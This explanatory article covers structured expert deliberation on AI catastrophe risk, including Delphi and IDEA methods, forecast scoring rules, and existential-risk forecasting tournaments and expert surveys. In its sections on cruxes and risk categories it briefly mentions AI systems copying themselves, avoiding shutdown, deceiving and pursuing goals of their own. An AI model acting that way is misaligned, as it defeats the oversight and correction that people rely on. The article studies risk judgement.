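# AI-assisted deliberation on the risks of advanced AI, and whether it improves judgement

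## What the process is for and how judgement is scored

AI-assisted deliberation on AI risk is the use of language models to help groups of people judge how likely and how serious the harms from advanced AI are. The participants may be AI researchers, practised forecasters or members of the public. They follow the set rules of a structured deliberation, in which each person gives a view with reasons, sees the others' views and reasons, and may then revise. The best-known versions of this process are decades older than language models. Language models have recently begun to do some of the organisers' work, and in some studies they replace the whole panel.

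A group might be asked how likely AI is to cause more than a million deaths within the next five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts a similar question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. No dataset can settle it, partly because there are so few cases to count. An actuary can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. For AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of data on harm traceable to AI systems. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper bound. Cybercrime has a longer record, which can partly anchor an estimate, but that record ages quickly because criminals may use different AI systems next year.

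Five years without the catastrophe would do little to show whether its chance was 1% or 20%. That result had a probability of 99% if the chance was 1%, and 80% if it was 20%, so it shifts the odds between the two views by a factor of only about 1.24. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) make a similar point in *Scalable Delphi* about quantities such as the chance that an attacker with given skills breaks into a given target, where any single case fits a wide range of underlying rates.

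That leaves judgement. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) divides the material used in decisions into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, speculation, which has almost none, and opinion, which falls in between. Dalkey thought good procedures could improve opinion, but he was much less sure that refining speculation helps a decision-maker. Some questions about AI catastrophe are probably closer to speculation, and an orderly procedure may do little more than organise that speculation.

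A deliberation can succeed in three separate ways. Its members may move closer to agreement, argue better, or make more accurate estimates. Most studies measure agreement or the quality of argument, which researchers can observe on the day. It may take years to find out whether the estimates were accurate.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the central idea of Delphi, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The phrase joins reliability to consensus, and the two can come apart. A Delphi study usually runs like this:

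1. The organisers write the question, define its terms and recruit a panel.
2. Each panellist answers alone, on a questionnaire, with an estimate and a rationale (the written reason for it).
3. The organisers send back a summary without names. It typically gives the median answer, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the main reasons for going higher or lower.
4. The panellists read the summary and answer again. The organisers may repeat this step once or twice more.
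5. After the last round the organisers calculate the group's answer, often as a median or a mean.

Dalkey had a reason for each part of the design. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, who may sway a meeting by talking most. Controlled feedback cuts out what he called noise, the talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem. The calculated group answer relieves the pressure to conform, because panellists can still disagree at the end and every opinion counts towards the result.

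Some pressure remains. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which panellists filled in four questionnaires, and the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. This puts the burden of argument on the outliers, and an outlier who is short of time can avoid it by moving towards the middle. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that the spread of answers usually narrowed from round to round, mainly between the first and the second.

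The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the panellists also talk to each other. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people use it to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Participants first clarify what the question means, look at the evidence and privately write down a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The organisers then show them how their answers compare with everyone else's. In the discussion, a facilitator helps the group resolve different readings of the question and test each other's evidence. Each participant then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these with a formula.

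Discussion matters most when the question is loosely worded. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a million deaths, and two armies use AI to choose targets in a war that kills that many. A panellist who says 2% and one who says 40% may expect the same events and disagree only about whether AI caused such deaths. But discussion also lets back in the dominant voices that Delphi keeps out, and the main protection is that panellists make their second estimates privately. They also don't have to agree on a group answer. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* applied the protocol to AI and human performance enhancement with 33 recruited participants. The organisers sought a shared understanding of technical terms but did not otherwise seek consensus. Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for their own estimates of AI risk.

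A citizens' assembly instead puts the question to members of the public, whatever they already know about AI. Organisers draw the members by lot, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several days, the members hear from experts and question them, talk in small groups with facilitators, and vote on recommendations. They can see who is speaking. They mostly produce advice about what a government should do. That advice can't be scored against later events as a forecast can, though an assembly may well discuss forecasts while forming it.

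### The four jobs given to AI

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to a figure that Lorenz and Fritz cite. Part of the work is reading, condensing and returning what people wrote, which language models can do quickly. They can also move closer to the estimate itself. Four jobs are worth telling apart:

- A model that summarises condenses rationales or transcripts for the organisers and for later readers. Saeri and colleagues had language models help with their experts' written comments and checked the output themselves. The obvious danger is a minority argument that drops out without anyone noticing.
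- An AI mediator turns the participants' contributions into a summary or a draft group statement and returns it to them. An omission here does more damage, because the participants revise their views in response to the text.
- An AI assistant works with one participant, who consults it while forming an estimate, perhaps to find past cases or objections. If all the panellists consult the same model, they may all pick up the same error, and averaging their answers will not remove it.
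- A simulated panel consists of several runs of one or more models, often with assigned expert roles, which answer in place of human panellists. Lorenz and Fritz tested this arrangement with a model as mediator too.

Each job needs a different comparison. A researcher can compare an AI summary with one that a person wrote from the same comments. To test an assistant, the researcher needs similar people who answer without it, preferably with a search engine and the same amount of time. To test a simulated panel, the researcher needs to compare its answers with those of human panels and, wherever possible, with the facts. A good result in one job is weak evidence about another, because a model may report an argument accurately but misjudge how much it should change an estimate.

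### How likely, and how much is too much

Suppose a panel settles on a 5% chance of the million deaths. Whether 5% is too high to accept is a separate question, and partly one of values. Murray and colleagues use an example from aviation, where the two questions are kept separate. The United States Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can be wrong about a part's failure rate, and experience may show that they were. The limit, however, is a decision about how much danger to tolerate, and people can't prove it wrong from flight records alone, though they can argue that it is too strict or too lax.

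In discussions of AI, it is easy to confuse how likely a catastrophe is with what should be done about it. Two panellists may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and disagree about whether developers should stop. Two others may put it at 1% and 20% and both want governments to license large training runs. A vote for licensing therefore shows little about how likely the voters think a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. They are comparing an estimate with limits that other people have chosen, and both are open to dispute.

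Dalkey looked for a way to test a group's value judgements but made little progress. He reported the prevailing opinion that such judgements are not true or accurate in any clear sense. He proposed three weaker tests: the judgements should not be capricious, they should converge when people see each other's answers, and similar groups should arrive at similar results. These tests measure stability and agreement, so a community that shared a prejudice could pass all three.

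The kind of disagreement also affects what deliberation can be expected to do. Saeri and colleagues judged that their panel's disputes about who is exposed to harm were largely factual, and that its disputes about who should take responsibility were largely normative. Better evidence should narrow the factual disputes but may not narrow the normative ones. If an AI mediator brings people closer together on a question of values, an accuracy score can't show whether the change was for the better. An organiser who wants to score accuracy therefore has to ask participants how likely an outcome is separately from which policy they favour.

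### Scoring estimates against outcomes

For questions that do resolve, let $p_i$ be the probability someone gave to event $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let $N$ be the number of questions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 20%, about 20% happen. To measure the mismatch, researchers commonly sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and calculate the expected calibration error:

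$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the forecast events that happened. For quantities such as a starfish count, Hemming and colleagues measure calibration by how often a person's intervals contain the true value. A well-calibrated person's 80% intervals should contain it about eight times in ten. They score the width of the intervals separately, because a person could capture the true value every time by giving intervals too wide to be useful.

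Probabilities have the same weakness. Imagine 100 possible events, of which 20 happen. One forecaster says 20% every time. Another says 100% for the 20 that happen and 0% for the rest. Both have a calibration error of zero, though only one of them can tell the events apart. The Brier score does separate them:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, the forecaster who always says 20% gets 0.16, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

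The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster would do best on average by saying 0%. With the squared distance, a forecast $p$ for an event whose true chance is $q$ has the expected score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from chance alone, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when $p = q$, so the best strategy is to state one's real belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper, and log loss has it too:

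$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, so the Brier score alone is a poor choice for rare disasters. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would have an infinite log loss. If the true chance is 1% and a panel says 0.1%, the mistake raises the panel's expected Brier score by less than 1% and its expected log loss by about a quarter. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so researchers should choose a rule before anyone sees the results.

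### Scoring the discussion

The Discourse Quality Index measures how people argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument, in which people settle on norms by giving and criticising reasons. A coder scores only the parts of each speech in a debate that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. The seven codes cover whether the speaker could speak without interruption, how complete the justification is, whether it appeals to a group's interest or to the common good, respect for the groups that a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, and whether the speaker tries to reach a compromise.

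Coders score justification from 0 to 3. A speaker who says only that governments should license large training runs gets 0. Adding "because AI could help people build weapons" raises the score to 1, since the speaker has given a reason but hasn't connected it to licensing. Explaining that a licence would let inspectors test for such abilities before release completes the argument and raises the score to 2. A speaker who gives two complete arguments gets 3. Coders do not check whether AI could help people build weapons or whether inspectors could detect that ability.

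Steenbergen and colleagues treated whether better discussion leads to better decisions as an open question for research. Bächtiger and Lindell noted that research had produced no threshold values for high or low quality, so a score on the index is informative mainly when compared with another score. The index also has to be adapted before it can be applied to discussions of probabilities, such as those in forecasting panels. A coder who followed the original instructions would skip the statement "the chance is 20%" because it contains no demand.

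### How a panel can agree and get worse

Five panellists estimate the probability of the million deaths at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, a mean of 15.4%. After they exchange reasons, all five settle on 5%. Suppose the true chance is 20%, which nobody on the panel can know.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group estimate (mean) | 15.4% | 5% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 13.7 points | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.162 | 0.183 |
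| Expected log loss | 0.508 | 0.640 |

The panellists now agree, but both accuracy scores are worse. The formula above gives a Brier score of about 0.162 before the discussion (0.160 + (0.154 − 0.20)²) and about 0.183 after it (0.160 + (0.05 − 0.20)²). Since chance accounts for 0.160 of each score, the avoidable part has grown more than tenfold. The discussion may still have been excellent. Perhaps the panellist at 5% gave the most complete argument and everybody listened with respect.

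The original disagreement had some value because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. Before the discussion, the five individuals had an average expected Brier score of 0.181, while the mean of their estimates had an expected score of 0.162. The gap of 0.019 is exactly the variance of their estimates, so averaging gives no improvement once everyone says 5%.

If the real chance were 5%, the same discussion would improve the expected Brier score from 0.058 to 0.048 by moving the estimate from 15.4% to 5%. The convergence improves the expected score if the real chance is below 10.2%, the midpoint of the two group estimates, and worsens it if the chance is higher. Dalkey saw this problem in his own experiments and welcomed a narrowing of opinion only if the group was not moving away from the correct answer. He could check this because he had asked almanac questions, such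 as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965.

A panel on AI catastrophe can't look up the correct answer, and a single outcome would probably mislead it. If the true chance is 20%, the catastrophe does not happen in four cases out of five. In each of those cases, a forecast of 5% gets a better Brier score than a more accurate one, 0.003 against 0.024. A researcher would need about 67 independent questions of this kind before the expected gap between the two forecasts' scores reached twice its standard error.

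## What structured deliberation achieves without AI

An AI tool for deliberation has to improve on what people already achieve without one. On questions with known answers, groups that follow a structured process usually make more accurate estimates than their average member. Much of that gain comes from averaging members' estimates, which requires no discussion.

### Questions with known answers

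In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people who answered separately in 12 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five of eight comparisons and lost in one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how well the results apply to experts.

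In Hemming and colleagues' Great Barrier Reef study of the IDEA protocol, eight groups of participants forecast 14 quantities. The groups' averages almost always beat the individuals' forecasts, and the discussion round improved both. Hannah Fraser and colleagues used a process built on IDEA to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (2023) reports that the groups classified 84% of the findings correctly, though that figure alone doesn't show how much the discussion contributed. Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues concluded in *Democratic forecast* (2022) that small groups predict better than either individuals or crowds.

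The Good Judgment Project, which was much larger, began in 2011 as an entry in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its volunteers predicted geopolitical events, and both training in probability and working in teams improved their accuracy. The organisers put the best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times describes in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the organisers had selected the superforecasters for their skill before grouping them, so discussion can't explain all of their accuracy.

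### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used similar methods on questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects.

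Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, which the organisers later merged so that the two groups had to engage with each other. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so participants also predicted what the others would forecast, which the organisers could check immediately.

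The experts and superforecasters ended far apart. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that many people had expected the groups to agree because the experts had the knowledge, the superforecasters were good at prediction, and each group could learn from the other.

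The gap was even wider on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Saeri and colleagues cite only the figure of roughly 3% from the tournament, as the forecasters' estimate. They don't mention that the more sceptical half of the participants had rejected that figure after months of argument.

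Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The tournament therefore largely failed to produce agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* provides some evidence on the accuracy of the forecasts. By the time it was published, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, all on near-term matters such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations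 below the median participant.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is the strongest result in the data, but it doesn't show whether four months of discussion improved or worsened the estimates, because an organiser could have taken a median without any discussion.

Two simple rules also did well. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend line. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. A researcher who tests an AI tool on a panel should still compare it with both rules and with the median of separate human estimates. All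 three are easy to produce, so a tool that can't beat them isn't worth adding to the process.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to try to find out what would settle the matter. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the tournament. They described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

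Researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptical and eleven were concerned. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts.

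| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

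(All the estimates are medians. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.)

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The medians moved slightly towards each other, but many participants did not attribute this to the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of these cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three might have made the same change just by following the news. Everyone took part in the discussion, so there was no comparison group that only followed the news, and the effect of the discussion could be smaller than the table suggests.

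The table also shows where the two groups agreed. Both thought powerful AI was very likely this century. They gave similar estimates of the likelihood of severe harm over a thousand years, counting a large fall in population or in human well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group expected much of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread across the whole millennium. The remaining disputes were about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

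Some of the sceptics were worried too. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". A panel that reports only its estimates would leave out this agreement about policy.

Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. The organisers wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly did not move the sceptics, but they said such a demonstration would matter to them. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Yet for the median pair of participants, the answer would on average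 shrink the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

It may seem odd that people could find a question important and expect it to change so little. The institute gives an example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance that some reassuring event happens, in which case the estimate falls to 6.2%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%. Consistency requires that the weighted average of the two possible later estimates equal the present one:

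$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

The reassuring event would cut this person's estimate by three-quarters, but it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the estimate rises by less than five percentage points. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would reduce the expected log loss to zero, while learning the answer to this question reduces it by about 5%. In the institute's matching example, a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% after an alarming event with a 20% chance of happening, and to 0.41% otherwise. That question reduces the expected log loss by about 9%. For at least half of each group, the project found a question with a reduction roughly in this range or larger.

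Near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, turned out to be weak cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to involve alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. A discussion that answered one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views.

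### Why they moved so little

In theory, this kind of disagreement should not persist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann about rational people who start with the same prior probabilities (those they hold before seeing the evidence). If their present estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those estimates must be the same. When real people still disagree, they may not be reasoning as the theorem requires, they may have started with different priors, or they may have seen different evidence and struggled to convey it.

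Karger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. The people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, which events could soon prove wrong. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

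This is suggestive, but the pattern in the forecasts could also arise without poor judgement. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than humans should give extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. The misjudgement of other people's forecasts is harder to explain away, since these participants had months to learn what the others thought. Even so, someone who misjudges how many people share a view can still be right about the view itself.

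The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence that participants were not simply being stubborn. They spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though people can do that without being open to those arguments. The organisers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the small changes in their views may not show how an undecided person would respond to the same arguments.

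Scientists who carry out adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked them whether their beliefs had changed. They reported some change in about 34% of responses, no change in 24%, and said it was complicated in about 41%. People may overstate their own open-mindedness, so the true rate of change may be lower. Several said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is progress that a median probability would not show.

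The second explanation is a difference in world view. The sceptics in the institute's collaboration tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be very unusual. The concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Each side can accept the other's facts and still choose its own starting point. *Why They Disagree* similarly sorts the premises behind public debates on AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. More data can settle a factual premise, but people can agree on the data and still disagree about which history AI resembles.

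It is also possible that the available evidence was too weak to move a reasonable person very far. Bayes' theorem makes this easy to check. Written in odds, it is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{catastrophe})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no catastrophe})}$$

Suppose the discussion turns up an argument that both sides judge to be twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The median sceptic should then go from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 40%. Both have correctly doubled their odds, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. Bringing the sceptic up to 25% would take evidence about 333 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and few arguments about the future are that strong.

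For this reason, a narrowing or widening gap is a bad measure of whether people listened. In odds, the concerned participants' median estimate fell by a quarter during the project, and the sceptics' median rose by about a fifth. Both changes are modest, but the second hardly shows in percentage points.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability can express this kind of ignorance. Imagine a die with a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that might or might not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Two people could agree on every fact about this die and still report those two different numbers. CSET favours methods that give both, calling the lower one belief and the upper one plausibility. Such differences in reporting probably can't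 explain the whole gap between 0.12% and 20%, but it would be useful to know how much of it would remain if each person gave a range.

Weak evidence and different starting points together fit the record best. The participants' cruxes imply that they expected to learn little from anything observable before 2030, and they kept arguing about which past cases were relevant. Motivated reasoning may well have contributed, and neither study can rule it out. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this was mainly because such a change would signal surprising new information, rather than because participants wanted to fit in, but it hasn't separated the two explanations.

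Which explanation is right matters for the design of AI tools. Participants in the adversarial collaboration already understood each other's arguments, so a model that improved understanding would have helped little. A model would help more by finding much stronger evidence, if such evidence exists.

### How short-range forecasts of AI progress have fared

One way out of the deadlock would be to see who has been right so far and trust them about the rest. The resolved tournament questions include four on AI progress, and the institute reports the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

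| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further out. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters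 expected less change than the experts on all six questions, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. The AI results are therefore not enough to conclude that the experts are better forecasters. The four AI questions also provide much less evidence than four independent questions would, because a single surprise about language models would affect them all.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Panellists explain their forecasts. LEAP is more a repeated survey than a deliberation, so it shows how informed people forecast AI but not what discussion adds. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most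 of the forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, which a median does not show, comes from disagreement between them, and half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

One of the panel's median forecasts soon proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

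According to a reader's comment on the same post, the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved just one each, but three between them, so the jump amounted to two more problems than AI systems could already solve. The forecast was still much too low, but with only 15 problems, each is worth nearly seven percentage points, which makes the test a noisy measure of AI progress.

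Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looked at a different survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI also read the few dozen rationales that respondents had shared. One likely reason for the Cybench error is that respondents stressed how hard the test was instead of extending its trend. The trend-line rule from the tournament might have helped them.

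Events have changed the LEAP panel's views somewhat. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

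The two groups converged more than participants in the tournament did, and without organised debate between them. Nine months of visible progress in AI may have brought their views closer than argument could. But the question was also easier to agree on, because a technology can be as important as electricity without causing deaths.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak grounds for trusting someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The tournament's most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks than the rest. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

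This is partly because a person estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 must judge both whether powerful AI will arrive and what will happen if it does. Benchmarks mainly provide evidence about whether it will arrive. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their median estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

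If powerful AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2090, there is less time to prepare and more of the century left in which a disaster could happen. The sceptics' low estimate of catastrophe also depended partly on their expectation of slow change, as the median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans suggests. Each benchmark that AI passes years earlier than forecast is some evidence against that expectation, but it doesn't show that advanced AI would develop dangerous goals or that people would fail to stop it if it did. A sceptic who was wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro should probably raise their estimate of catastrophe a little, but the resolved forecasts give no way to work out how much.

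More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. These questions will show whether the same people are as accurate over eight years as over three, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

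## Setting the question and choosing the panel

Organisers who want an answer before 2100 can ask about a nearer date. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm from AI up to September 2030. The researchers made many of the choices that shaped the results before they used any AI tool.

### The study and its main results

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. They answered online in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

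They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Experts who claimed the field | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
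|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

(The probabilities are means. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. "Competitive dynamics" are races that push developers to release unsafe systems.)

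Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. These were three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The experts judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable. They said most of the responsibility for reducing the risks lay with governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

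The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the mean each time. The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. All five intervals overlap, so the order of the risks in the table is uncertain.

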